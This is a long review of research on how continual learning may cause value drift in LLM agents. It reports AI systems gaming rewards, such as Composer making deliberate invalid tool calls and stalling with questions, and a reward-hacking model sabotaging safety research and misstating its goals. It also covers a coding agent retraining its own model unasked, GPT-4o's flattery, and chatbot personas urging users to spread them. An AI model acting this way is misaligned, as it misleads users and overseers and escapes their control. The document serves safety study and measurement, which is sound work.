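A 2026 sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, "Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents", predicts three ways an agent's values could change. One of its posts, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, begins with the training data. Before release, developers can remove tasks that reward bad conduct and add examples of good conduct. An agent that learns on the job trains on whatever tasks it encounters there, and it gets better at whatever the job rewards. The post compares this with people who become less honest about their time when they are paid by the billable hour.

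Reflection could also change an agent's goals. An agent trained to be helpful and honest will meet cases where it can't be both, and it may resolve the conflict by always putting one first. It may also come to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler one, a process the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization. A person does this when they start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. New beliefs can also change an agent's goals. An agent that values the welfare of conscious beings, and then concludes that consciousness is an illusion, has to work out what it values now. A continual learner could keep such conclusions and act on them in later sessions.

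The last prediction is that values will spread between copies of a model through shared notes or weight updates. A copy that comes to want influence over later copies has a reason to write notes that pass this wish on, while a copy with a harmless quirk does not. Alex Mallen, whom the post cites, argues that influence-seeking values are therefore especially likely to spread. This resembles natural selection, with values in place of genes.

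These processes could reinforce one another. An agent might pick up a bad habit at work, turn it into a general goal by reflecting on it, and pass the goal to other copies. According to the post, all three are more dangerous if nobody can read the updates and nothing limits how far they can move the model from the version developers tested.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Later researchers have confirmed this repeatedly, so the interesting question now is which harmless examples weaken refusals.

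Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, studied this with Dolly, a public collection of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. They calculated the size of each example's gradient, which shows how strongly training on it would change the model's weights. They then trained copies of two models, each on 3,000 examples chosen at random, from the middle of the range of gradient sizes, or from those with the largest gradients. The table shows how often harmful requests from a standard test succeeded after this training.

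| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients were typically tasks with very short answers. For example, the model might be trained to answer only "yes" when asked whether a film review is favourable, where it would otherwise have written a paragraph. These examples are harmless, but the model has to change a lot to produce such short answers. Bach and colleagues think that these large changes undo safety training, which is small compared with the original training on text, and pull the model back towards its earlier state. Copies trained on these examples gave answers closer to those of the original text-trained model than copies trained on examples with medium gradients did. The direction in which the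 examples pushed the weights gave much weaker support for this explanation.

Training in stages also did considerable damage. After Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, had learned four tasks in succession, harmful requests succeeded 16.6% of the time. A coding assistant that learns from one-word approvals and terse corrections might therefore stop refusing some harmful requests, even if every user meant well. This is a guess, since Bach and colleagues did not train on such feedback.

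### Emergent misalignment

Further training can remove a model's refusals, but it can also make the model behave badly when no one has asked for anything harmful. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by asserting that AI should enslave humanity, and the researchers called this emergent misalignment. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that the same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as serving an educational purpose. The models had evidently learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

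The rate of misbehaviour varies widely between experiments. In 2025, Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found that 0.68% of their answers were misaligned, up from 0.07% before the training. Training on bad advice can have a much larger effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models fine-tuned on such advice, one each for medicine, finance and sports. Each model gave 1,344 answers to questions outside its training topic, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers were misaligned, respectively.

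Some models seem to resist emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce it in 12 open-weight models, and only two became misaligned consistently across repeated training runs. These cases were concentrated among the largest models, so the results give no reason to expect bigger models to be safer. Resistance can also depend on the topic of the training data. According to Kaplan, training on insecure code had relatively little effect on Qwen 2.5 models, but training on bad medical advice made one of them misaligned.

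In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained models alternately on bad and good data. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that superficial features of the data strongly affected it. Earlier work had suggested that a little training on good data quickly repairs a misaligned model, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for differences in answer length. So emergent misalignment is real, but the rate measured on one dataset is weak evidence of how another model would respond to other data.

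Evans offered an explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). A chatbot's model plays the character of an assistant, and its training text contains few characters who are malicious only when writing Python code and kind and honest about everything else. A generally malicious character also fits the new examples and is much more common in that text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment spreads broadly but unevenly across questions. They could partly predict the pattern from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, which fits the idea that the new training draws on something already in the model.

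Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, that were individually harmless but together matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to identify as Hitler and express his political views, although the training data contained no politics. A deployed system is unlikely to receive these 90 facts by chance, but it could receive other combinations whose meaning nobody notices. If Evans is right, checking training examples one at a time won't be enough to prevent such changes.

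The new character may also appear only in certain settings. In another experiment, the team trained a model on recipes, of which only those with fish or seafood contained a harmful ingredient. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but it suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. An assistant that learned bad habits from one group of customers could similarly pass a general test and misbehave only in conversations that resembled theirs.

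### Learning from rewards and experience

Researchers supplied the bad examples in these experiments, but a system that learns in use may produce its own, which is closer to what the LessWrong sequence predicts. Kaplan describes 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that learned to cheat for rewards while training on coding tasks. The model then did badly on six alignment tests, which covered sabotage and pretending to be aligned. Evans told Qureshi that the model tried to sabotage safety research when Anthropic used it for that work in a real codebase.

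Self-training can weaken safety habits even when the model doesn't cheat. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. All the models gave fewer safe answers after this training. Two models tracked over 200 training steps became gradually less safe, although the invented problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent that taught itself to use a computer no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites. These agents became less cautious, but the tests don't show that they gained new goals.

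Stored text also had a large effect, even though the weights did not change. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through programming tasks for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before this and 54.4% with its notes in its context, while successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Instructing the agent to treat the notes only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

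Another experiment shows how a single experience can make an agent's behaviour worse. A simulated customer service agent answered requests for 100 rounds and remembered the ratings it received. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. In the preceding ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Each measurement used only ten test questions, so the exact timing is uncertain.

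The researchers also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory held records of past actions and the feedback they had received. In one, a medical agent that had succeeded with reassurance and breathing exercises recommended them to a person who had been shot. Across seven models, the average rate of unsafe responses was 71.8%, compared with zero when the models had no memory. Because the researchers designed the memories to mislead, this rate doesn't predict how often real memories would lead to unsafe responses. But it shows that capable models can follow a pattern of past success into an obviously bad decision, much as the Polish grebes returned to ponds where they had fed well the year before.

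### Reflection, and spread between copies

The prediction about reflection is still supported almost entirely by argument. The LessWrong post gives plausible reasons for an agent to examine its goals. Developers may even want this, and the post quotes Anthropic's hope that Claude will reflect on its values and come to endorse them as its own. But an agent can think hard about how to do a task without asking whether the task is worth doing. The post also acknowledges that several other researchers hold conflicting views about what would trigger value systematization.

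To test directly whether lasting reflection changes an agent's priorities, researchers could give it two conflicting goals, let it save its conclusions over many sessions, and then check whether its priorities have changed in situations it never reflected on. A control agent could do the same work without saving anything. If only the agent with memory changed, its saved conclusions would be the likely cause.

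Work that Evans described to Qureshi bears on whether values can spread from one model to another. A model that had learned to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out numbers associated with owls, but another model trained on the rest also came to prefer owls. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model, as all copies of a deployed system do. If developers train the next version on what the copies have written, removing the visibly bad passages may not keep bad values from spreading to it. However, a liking for owls is much simpler than a value such as honesty and may spread more easily.

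Models can also influence one another through conversation alone. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, gave agents opposing views on a contested policy and measured their opinions with a fixed questionnaire. Without discussion, every agent kept its side for 20 rounds in all five models tested this way. When the agents talked to one another, GPT-4.1 agents stayed in separate camps and Claude Sonnet 5 agents partly did, while the camps dissolved among agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

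The experiment shows that testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves in a group. But the researchers had assigned these opinions to the models, and a good assistant may be right to drop an assigned opinion after hearing the other side. The models' own values might not change as easily.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) studies agents that consult a memory of their own results. An agent that breaks a rule and gets a higher reward is more likely to break it again, and other agents may copy it until breaking the rule becomes normal. Agents can copy a successful strategy this way without any wish to influence others. Mallen's argument includes a more worrying process, in which a value spreads because it motivates an agent to spread it. The evidence for this process is still anecdotal. The LessWrong post cites chatbot personas that encouraged users to publish text that other people could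 use to call up the same persona. The personas depended on humans to carry the text from one conversation to the next.

### Measuring drift

A model's answers to the same question vary, and the AI judge that scores them makes mistakes, so a study may report drift when nothing has changed. Kaplan calculates that a researcher would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version of the model to reliably detect a rise in the share of misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9%. Many studies ask only a handful of questions, and repeating them thousands of times doesn't make up for having so few.

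In October 2026, Kaplan published a method meant to avoid this problem. It uses 30 questions to test whether a model turns down chances to gain resources or power beyond what its task needs, and another 30 to test whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. A further 35 questions are harmful requests the model should refuse. The method measures drift as the change in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points.

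The method's most important check is a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan ran this test on 40 combinations of model and settings. On the questions about resources and power, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points, and the difference looked statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance at the usual 5% level. A reported drift of 2 points would therefore be weak evidence of a real change. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the judge, so asking more questions helps more than finding a better judge. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

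Kaplan then caused drift on purpose by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying how many were subtly harmful. He tested Qwen both with and without written reasoning before its answers. The table shows the drift on the questions about resources and power, compared with a model trained only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
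|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice looked as good as the one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same model's score dropped 30 points. About 256 tokens of reasoning, roughly a paragraph or two, hid most of the change. The written reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model was not concealing bad intentions. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets the earlier safety training take effect. In either case, an operator who turns reasoning off to save money could expose a change that the safety tests missed.

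The results in the table are also somewhat reassuring about ordinary use. When 25% of the answers were harmful, the drift was too small to distinguish from noise even with reasoning off, and few deployed systems would learn from feedback that is a quarter harmful. But the noise could hide a drift of several points, and a system that keeps learning for years might accumulate many changes of that size.

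Kaplan also put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation instead of training on them. The unmodified Qwen showed no drift and gave no harmful medical advice. This seems to conflict with the large effect of stored notes in Shao and colleagues' experiment. The results may differ because Kaplan ran this test only with reasoning on. It may also matter that Shao and colleagues' notes held strategies that had worked on coding tasks, and the harmful requests also asked for code.

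Researchers can also look for drift inside the network by tracking patterns of activity associated with traits such as power-seeking. In Kaplan's experiments, these readings rose steadily with the share of harmful advice in the training data, even when the model's answers looked fine. But training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful advice then did, without making the answers worse. The readings are therefore good for detecting that a model has changed but poor for judging whether the change is bad.

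Testing a model before an update may not reveal how it will behave afterwards. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues built models that passed standard safety tests but answered harmful questions after a single training step on harmless data.

### The figure of 1,000 interactions

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reports a simulation in which agents' behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions. The simulation treats drift as diffusion, the process that spreads a drop of ink through still water. In the simplest version, each interaction nudges the agent's behaviour in a random direction, and many of the nudges cancel out. After n nudges of size s, the typical distance from the starting point is

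s × √n.

If s is 0.01, then 1,000 interactions move the agent about 0.32. If all the nudges went the same way, they would move it 10.

The figure of 1,000 therefore depends heavily on the assumed size of each nudge and on the choice of what distance counts as significant. With nudges twice as large, the agent would travel the same distance in 250 interactions, and with nudges half as large it would need 4,000. Chu calls the figure an order-of-magnitude estimate and warns that real experience may vary much more or less than the simulated kind. Simple diffusion leaves out any steady pressure in one direction, such as CodeBot's users complaining about refusals, and any force that pulls behaviour back.

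The origin of the figure is doubtful too. Chu attributes the simulation to Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, but the main text of the May 2026 version of that paper has no diffusion model or simulation. It instead calculates a limit on the error that builds up when an agent repeatedly summarises its own notes. If each summary adds an error of at most ε, then T summaries add at most T × ε. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. After several summaries, the notes describe someone who loves very spicy food, and the agent recommends ghost pepper wings.

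*Agent Drift* (2026) reports a very different figure, also from a simulation. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, when a stability score devised for the purpose fell below 0.85. Neither number is a sound basis for deciding how long a real system can safely run.

### Lost refusals and changed goals

Researchers often count both a lost refusal and a changed goal as misalignment, but one can occur without the other. The clearest example is the models Kaplan trained only on correct medical advice. With reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after the training, and Llama's fell by 19. Yet on the questions about resources and power, Qwen's share of aligned answers rose from 82.8% to 87.8%, and Llama's fell by only about 2 points. The models had become more compliant but not more self-interested. Kaplan had not planned this comparison,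 and the refusal rates are rough because they are based on only 35 harmful requests, but a 31-point drop is too large to dismiss as noise.

Training on harmful advice had a much larger effect. Qwen with reasoning off, trained entirely on harmful advice, was 43 points less likely to turn down extra resources or power and 17 points less likely to accept being stopped or modified.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) builds this distinction into a test of eight kinds of bad behaviour. It reports refusals separately and compares each harmful training set with a matching harmless one. The kind of misbehaviour also depends on the training. In earlier work described in the paper, models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to recommend harmful things.

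A model's answers may change broadly without a change in its goals. Kaplan favours the view that emergent misalignment is mainly the erosion of earlier safety training. According to Evans, the model has taken on a different character. Erosion should leave the model behaving more like the original text-trained model, while a new character should pursue similar ends in many different situations. Kaplan's questions can't settle this, because they only test what a model says it would do.

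The cheating model that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied is better evidence of a changed goal because it attempted sabotage. Evans says it sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful. These statements are not proof, since a model's account of its own goals can be wrong, but they are consistent with the attempted sabotage. After further safety training in ordinary conversation, the model appeared well behaved in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

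## Records of AI systems updated during use

In nearly all the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose what the model learned from. When a company updates a model in response to use, its customers largely determine the training signal. These updates are therefore closer to what a continually learning system would face, but records of them are weak evidence of what caused a change, because companies often alter several things at once and many keep no unchanged copy running for comparison. The records also can't show how often updates go wrong, because companies may have to explain embarrassing failures and will gladly announce large improvements, but have little reason to report updates that nobody noticed.

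### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours, it was repeating racist and political remarks and then began producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. A spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", and Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised on 25 March.

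It is unclear how much Tay learned from its users, although the usual lesson is that they taught it to be racist. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, written about a year later, states that Tay used people's replies to refine its conversational model. Microsoft's explanation fits several possibilities. A chatbot can repeat a phrase someone has just sent it without learning anything. The offensive tweets that Tay composed itself could have come from changed weights, stored replies, or earlier messages still in its input. Tay is good evidence that hostile users can quickly change what a system produces, but because its weights may not have changed, it is poor evidence about how weight changes affect a model's values.

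### GPT-4o and user ratings

Much more is known about GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. OpenAI trained and tested each new version before releasing it, so the model did not learn continuously, but the training drew partly on how people had used earlier versions.

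For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and newer data. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

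Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest criticism of a business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share w of the total reward, training favours flattery when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w,

which is true once w exceeds about 29%. A change that raises the share from 10% to 20% leaves the honest answer ahead. A second change of the same size also looks safe if developers test it separately, but the two together raise the share to 30%, and flattery wins.

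OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. The company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had just trained the model to earn good ratings, so the trial was unlikely to show that the ratings were a bad guide. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because users had responded well.

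The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday, the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

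The shift toward flattery was value drift, since OpenAI's published principles discouraged flattery and the company had not intended the change. It was easy to reverse because OpenAI still had the old version and the new one did nothing to prevent its replacement. An update meant partly to bring in newer data had also changed the model's character. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change in the update may have contributed, but it gave a clear mechanism only for the user ratings. The case shows how easily a company can ship newer data and a change in character together, but not that a model has to become more flattering to learn new facts.

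### Retraining every few hours

The company behind the code editor Cursor has shortened the cycle from months to hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how it trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, Tab earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and gets 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

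0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so Tab does best to show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

The company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. It works this fast because the training method requires data on how the current version behaves, so each update makes the earlier data stale. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them. The number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so almost all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

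*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports using a similar method on Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the result. Composer's developer can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison tested on users, the updated version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster.

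The training also produced two unwanted behaviors. Composer calls tools to do things such as read files, and the developers at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Invalid calls were therefore never penalized, so Composer learned to make them deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the developers had not noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward is also zero when it makes no suggestion, which suits a tool that should often suggest nothing. For an agent that is given tasks to complete, a similar rule can make avoiding hard work the best strategy. This could even improve some of the company's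 figures, since a model that attempts only safe edits will have fewer of them deleted.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulated training, because people trying to get work done are less likely than a benchmark to reward it. This is plausible for code, which has to run, but less so for conversation, where people may enjoy the fault. Many GPT-4o users evidently enjoyed its flattery, and their ratings helped produce it.

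The LessWrong post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes a safer version of Cursor's procedure, in which a model would get a small amount of character training before each daily release. Jackson and colleagues describe no character training for Composer. Cursor checks each version for significant regressions, but the only test Jackson and colleagues name is the company's own CursorBench, and they report no results on refusals or on whether the model accepts correction. Composer learned ways to earn reward without doing the work, and nobody has shown whether these habits affected its behaviour elsewhere, as learning to cheat did in the controlled experiments.

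Frequent releases also make a fault harder to trace. OpenAI first acted about three days after it began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. If it had released a new version every five hours, about 14 more would have appeared in that time, each trained on people's reactions to the one before. The developers would have to work out which version to return to, and they would lose anything useful the model had learned after that version.

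People decided to retrain these models, but Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent retrained a model without being told to. The agent was asked to fix a faulty application, and it retrained and replaced the model that both it and the application ran on.

### Personas that spread as text

Behaviour can also spread from one conversation to another without any change to the weights. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, belonging to people who seemed unusually attached to a chatbot persona. Many of these users believed they had "awakened" it. The personas' messages shared themes, especially spirals, recursion and the personas' own consciousness, and encouraged users to help create more such personas.

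The users did this with two kinds of text. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. "Spores" are fuller records of a particular persona, which a user can paste into a new conversation to restore it. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, a later model, and they worked about half the time. Users also moved personas to other companies' models, often apparently because the chatbot had suggested it.

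The update here is a change in the text that people circulate, and it happens whenever someone edits or pastes a prompt. A text spreads if it produces a persona that people like enough to share. The persona doesn't have to want to spread, and Lopez makes the same point about biological parasites, which need not intend to harm their hosts. But a persona that urges its user to post seeds is more likely to spread than one that doesn't, and Mallen worries about this process.

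The model's weights probably still affected how the personas began. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. The flattering update came too late to have caused this rise, so Lopez suspects an earlier update, on 27 March. A feature that let ChatGPT remember past conversations followed on 10 April, and users said it contributed. GPT-4o seemed to be almost the only model in which these personas appeared without a seed. The seeds and spores that people had already posted remained available to anyone after OpenAI withdrew the flattering version.

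Lopez's evidence comes from people who chose to post about their chatbots, so it can't show what share of users had such an experience, or how many tried a seed without effect. Lopez thinks most of the relationships were harmful because the persona reinforced the user's false beliefs, but most did not involve psychosis, and a few seemed to help. A persona's aims are also hard to separate from its user's. For example, the personas that opposed the spiral ideas seemed to mirror their users' views.

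*Persona Parasitology* suggests using the biology of parasites to make predictions about the personas, which would test the comparison better than more examples would. Many users posted long manifestos written by their personas, often explicitly to get these ideas into the training data of later models. If developers train on such text without filtering it, a persona that began in one frozen model could influence the weights of the next.

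### Work with a measurable aim

Continual learning looks much safer in the Bosch maintenance study, where cost-related indicators dropped by 40%. Feuerriegel compared it with a broad range of methods, including plain fine-tuning, methods that learn from data as it arrives, and a separate model for each configuration. Several of these also learn from new data, so the gain depended on how the models learned as well as whether they did.

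The study is an experiment on Bosch's data, and live use could bring problems that the data doesn't contain. Still, the feedback here is hard to corrupt, because whether a machine breaks down doesn't depend on the model's tone or on anyone's complaints. The products changed, but the aim of keeping costs down did not, and the model has no refusals that updates could weaken. The study can therefore show that continual learning keeps skills up to date, but not how it would affect values.

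*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce forgetting when a company cannot store its old data. A network trained by gradient descent tends to place the boundary between categories as far as possible from the nearest examples, so its weights contain information about those examples. The method uses the weights to reconstruct approximate old data and mixes it with the new data during training. This gave large improvements on standard image collections and on data from Bosch's machines.

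Bosch also has a live chatbot that learns from its users and answers questions about repairs on a production line. Its updates go into a knowledge graph, a database of linked information about past faults. According to *SuSi-RAG* (2026), the chatbot gave 10,664 answers in eight months. Users flagged 529 of them, and maintenance experts confirmed that 400 were wrong. Almost a quarter of the flagged answers were not confirmed as errors, so a system that learned directly from every flag would have treated some good answers as bad. OpenAI did not have experts review thumbs-down ratings in this way when it turned them into a reward.

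A system that relies on complaints learns only about the errors that people notice. The confirmed error rate is 3.75%, but nobody checked the answers that users had not flagged. If one in twenty of those was also wrong, the true rate would be about 8.5%.

Some companies compare an updated system with an alternative under the same conditions. Since 2021, Lyft has used software that keeps learning which driver to send to which passenger. Lyft tested it by switching back and forth between the old and new software, because giving the new software to half the passengers would be a poor test when both halves share the same drivers. Behdin and colleagues report that the learning version brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue and shortened pickup times. *CARE* (2026), a paper on a customer service model, compares each new version only with the existing system over the same period,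 because the mix of requests keeps changing. Replacing the existing system completely would cut the cost of each service order by 70.5%.

These comparisons are much better evidence of improvement than a company's before-and-after figures, but they cover only what the company chose to measure. Pickup times and serving costs would look the same if a customer service model had become less willing to admit a mistake.

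## Designs that freeze some parts and let others learn

A developer can freeze some parts of a system and let others learn, or let all the parts learn at different speeds. A simple calculation illustrates what the choice depends on, using invented numbers that don't describe any real system.

### How fast should a system learn?

Suppose a single number describes the right behaviour, such as how cautious an assistant should be about security questions. At each step, the right value shifts at random with variance q. The system gets feedback that equals the right value plus random noise with variance r, and it moves a fraction h of the way from its current behaviour towards that feedback. In the long run, its mean squared error is

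(h²r + q) / (h(2 − h)).

If h is large, the system fits the noise, and if h is small, it lags behind the real changes. With r = 1 and q = 0.0001, the best h is near 0.01 and the error is about 0.01. Learning ten times faster or slower raises the error to about 0.05.

A frozen system that starts out exactly right beats this learner for about the first 80 steps, because it ignores the noise. But its expected squared error grows by 0.0001 each step and reaches 1 after 10,000 steps. If q is zero, freezing is best, because the frozen system's error stays at zero.

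If the feedback also has a constant bias, b, the long-run error rises by b² at any h above zero. When b is 0.3, the learner's error rises from 0.01 to about 0.10, and the frozen system stays ahead for about 1,000 steps. Slower learning averages out noise but only delays the effect of bias. The learner absorbs half the bias in 69 steps when h is 0.01, and in about 690 when h is 0.001. The user ratings behind GPT-4o's flattery had this kind of bias, so collecting more of them would not have helped.

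Like the earlier rule for when learning is worthwhile, the calculation implies that an AI should learn facts about software quickly. It also implies that the AI should learn values slowly or not at all if those values change slowly and users' feedback about them is biased.

### Fixed weights with readable notes

The simplest design freezes all the weights and lets the system learn by writing notes. In terms of the calculation, h is zero for the weights and high for the notes.

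Keeping notes can help agents with demanding work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five leading agents on nine families of related machine-learning research tasks and let them keep code, hypotheses and procedures from earlier tasks. On average, the agents did better within a fixed budget because they reached stronger solutions sooner. But an agent could lose the whole benefit if it stuck too closely to its earlier work, searched too little for improvements or submitted the wrong candidate at the end.

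Notes can also make an agent less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that even harmless stored experience had this effect, mainly because of records about carrying out tasks. Storing examples of refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour but made the agents refuse too much. The tests did not cover agents that accumulate experience indefinitely.

Bad notes are easier to remove than bad habits in the weights, but someone has to find them first. An agent that wrote ten notes a day would have 365,000 after a century. Deleting all the notes would restore the system that testers examined, but it would also delete everything useful the agent had learned.

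### Protected values and learnable skills

Another design lets some weights learn and protects the rest. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a separation between "stable" components, which hold safety behaviours, and "plastic" ones, which learn during use. It also points out that today's models have no such separation.

Developers can already freeze a model's original weights and train a small add-on. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), reports that giving new tasks their own modules can almost eliminate forgetting, but the separation may stop the model from using what it learned in one task to help with another.

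Freezing the original weights does not protect the model's values, however, because its answers also depend on the add-on. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which very small add-ons in only a few layers caused emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights.

The philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web suggests how a design might better separate the parts that stay fixed from the parts that learn. Experience bears directly on beliefs at the edge of the web, while those near the centre, such as the rules of logic, rarely change. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan puts fundamental values near the centre as well, and asks whether developers could build a core that new data doesn't change.

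Neural networks may already have something like a core. Chan cites evidence that further training often adds a shallow "wrapper" around existing circuits. But a model's safety training may be part of that wrapper rather than the core. In another of Chan's examples, someone turned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b back into a plain text-continuer by training it on a small collection of web text. In that model, the core was the ability to continue text, and the assistant's character was part of the wrapper.

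A well-protected core could also be too resistant to evidence. People often defend a central belief by adding another assumption. For example, someone who catches a trusted friend in a lie may assume, sometimes correctly, that the friend had a good reason. A system with a core rule to obey a certain government might similarly explain away evidence that the government no longer exists. Chan leaves open how developers could ensure that the core contains the right beliefs, and treats how flexible a model's values should be as partly a question for society.

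### When should an AI's desires stop changing?

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes imagines a future AI that resembles the brain and learns beliefs and desires by separate processes. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's beliefs, while finding a new activity pleasant creates a desire to do it again. The AI's developers could switch off the process that changes its desires and let it keep updating its beliefs.

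Byrnes thinks developers would face a dilemma. If they keep updating the AI's desires, these will match its reward more and more closely, including the reward's mistakes. An AI that gets a reward when people approve of it might eventually force them to approve. If the developers stop the updates, the AI keeps whatever desires it has at that moment, and those may depend on accidents of training.

The AI's frozen desires may also stop making sense as its beliefs change. Suppose it wants "human flourishing", which it associates with things such as health, freedom and pleasure. A new technology might increase some of these and destroy others. A person unsure about it could think it over and see how they felt, because the brain's steering part keeps responding to new thoughts. An AI with frozen desires would get no such response, and Byrnes expects it to make mistakes that people would find blatant.

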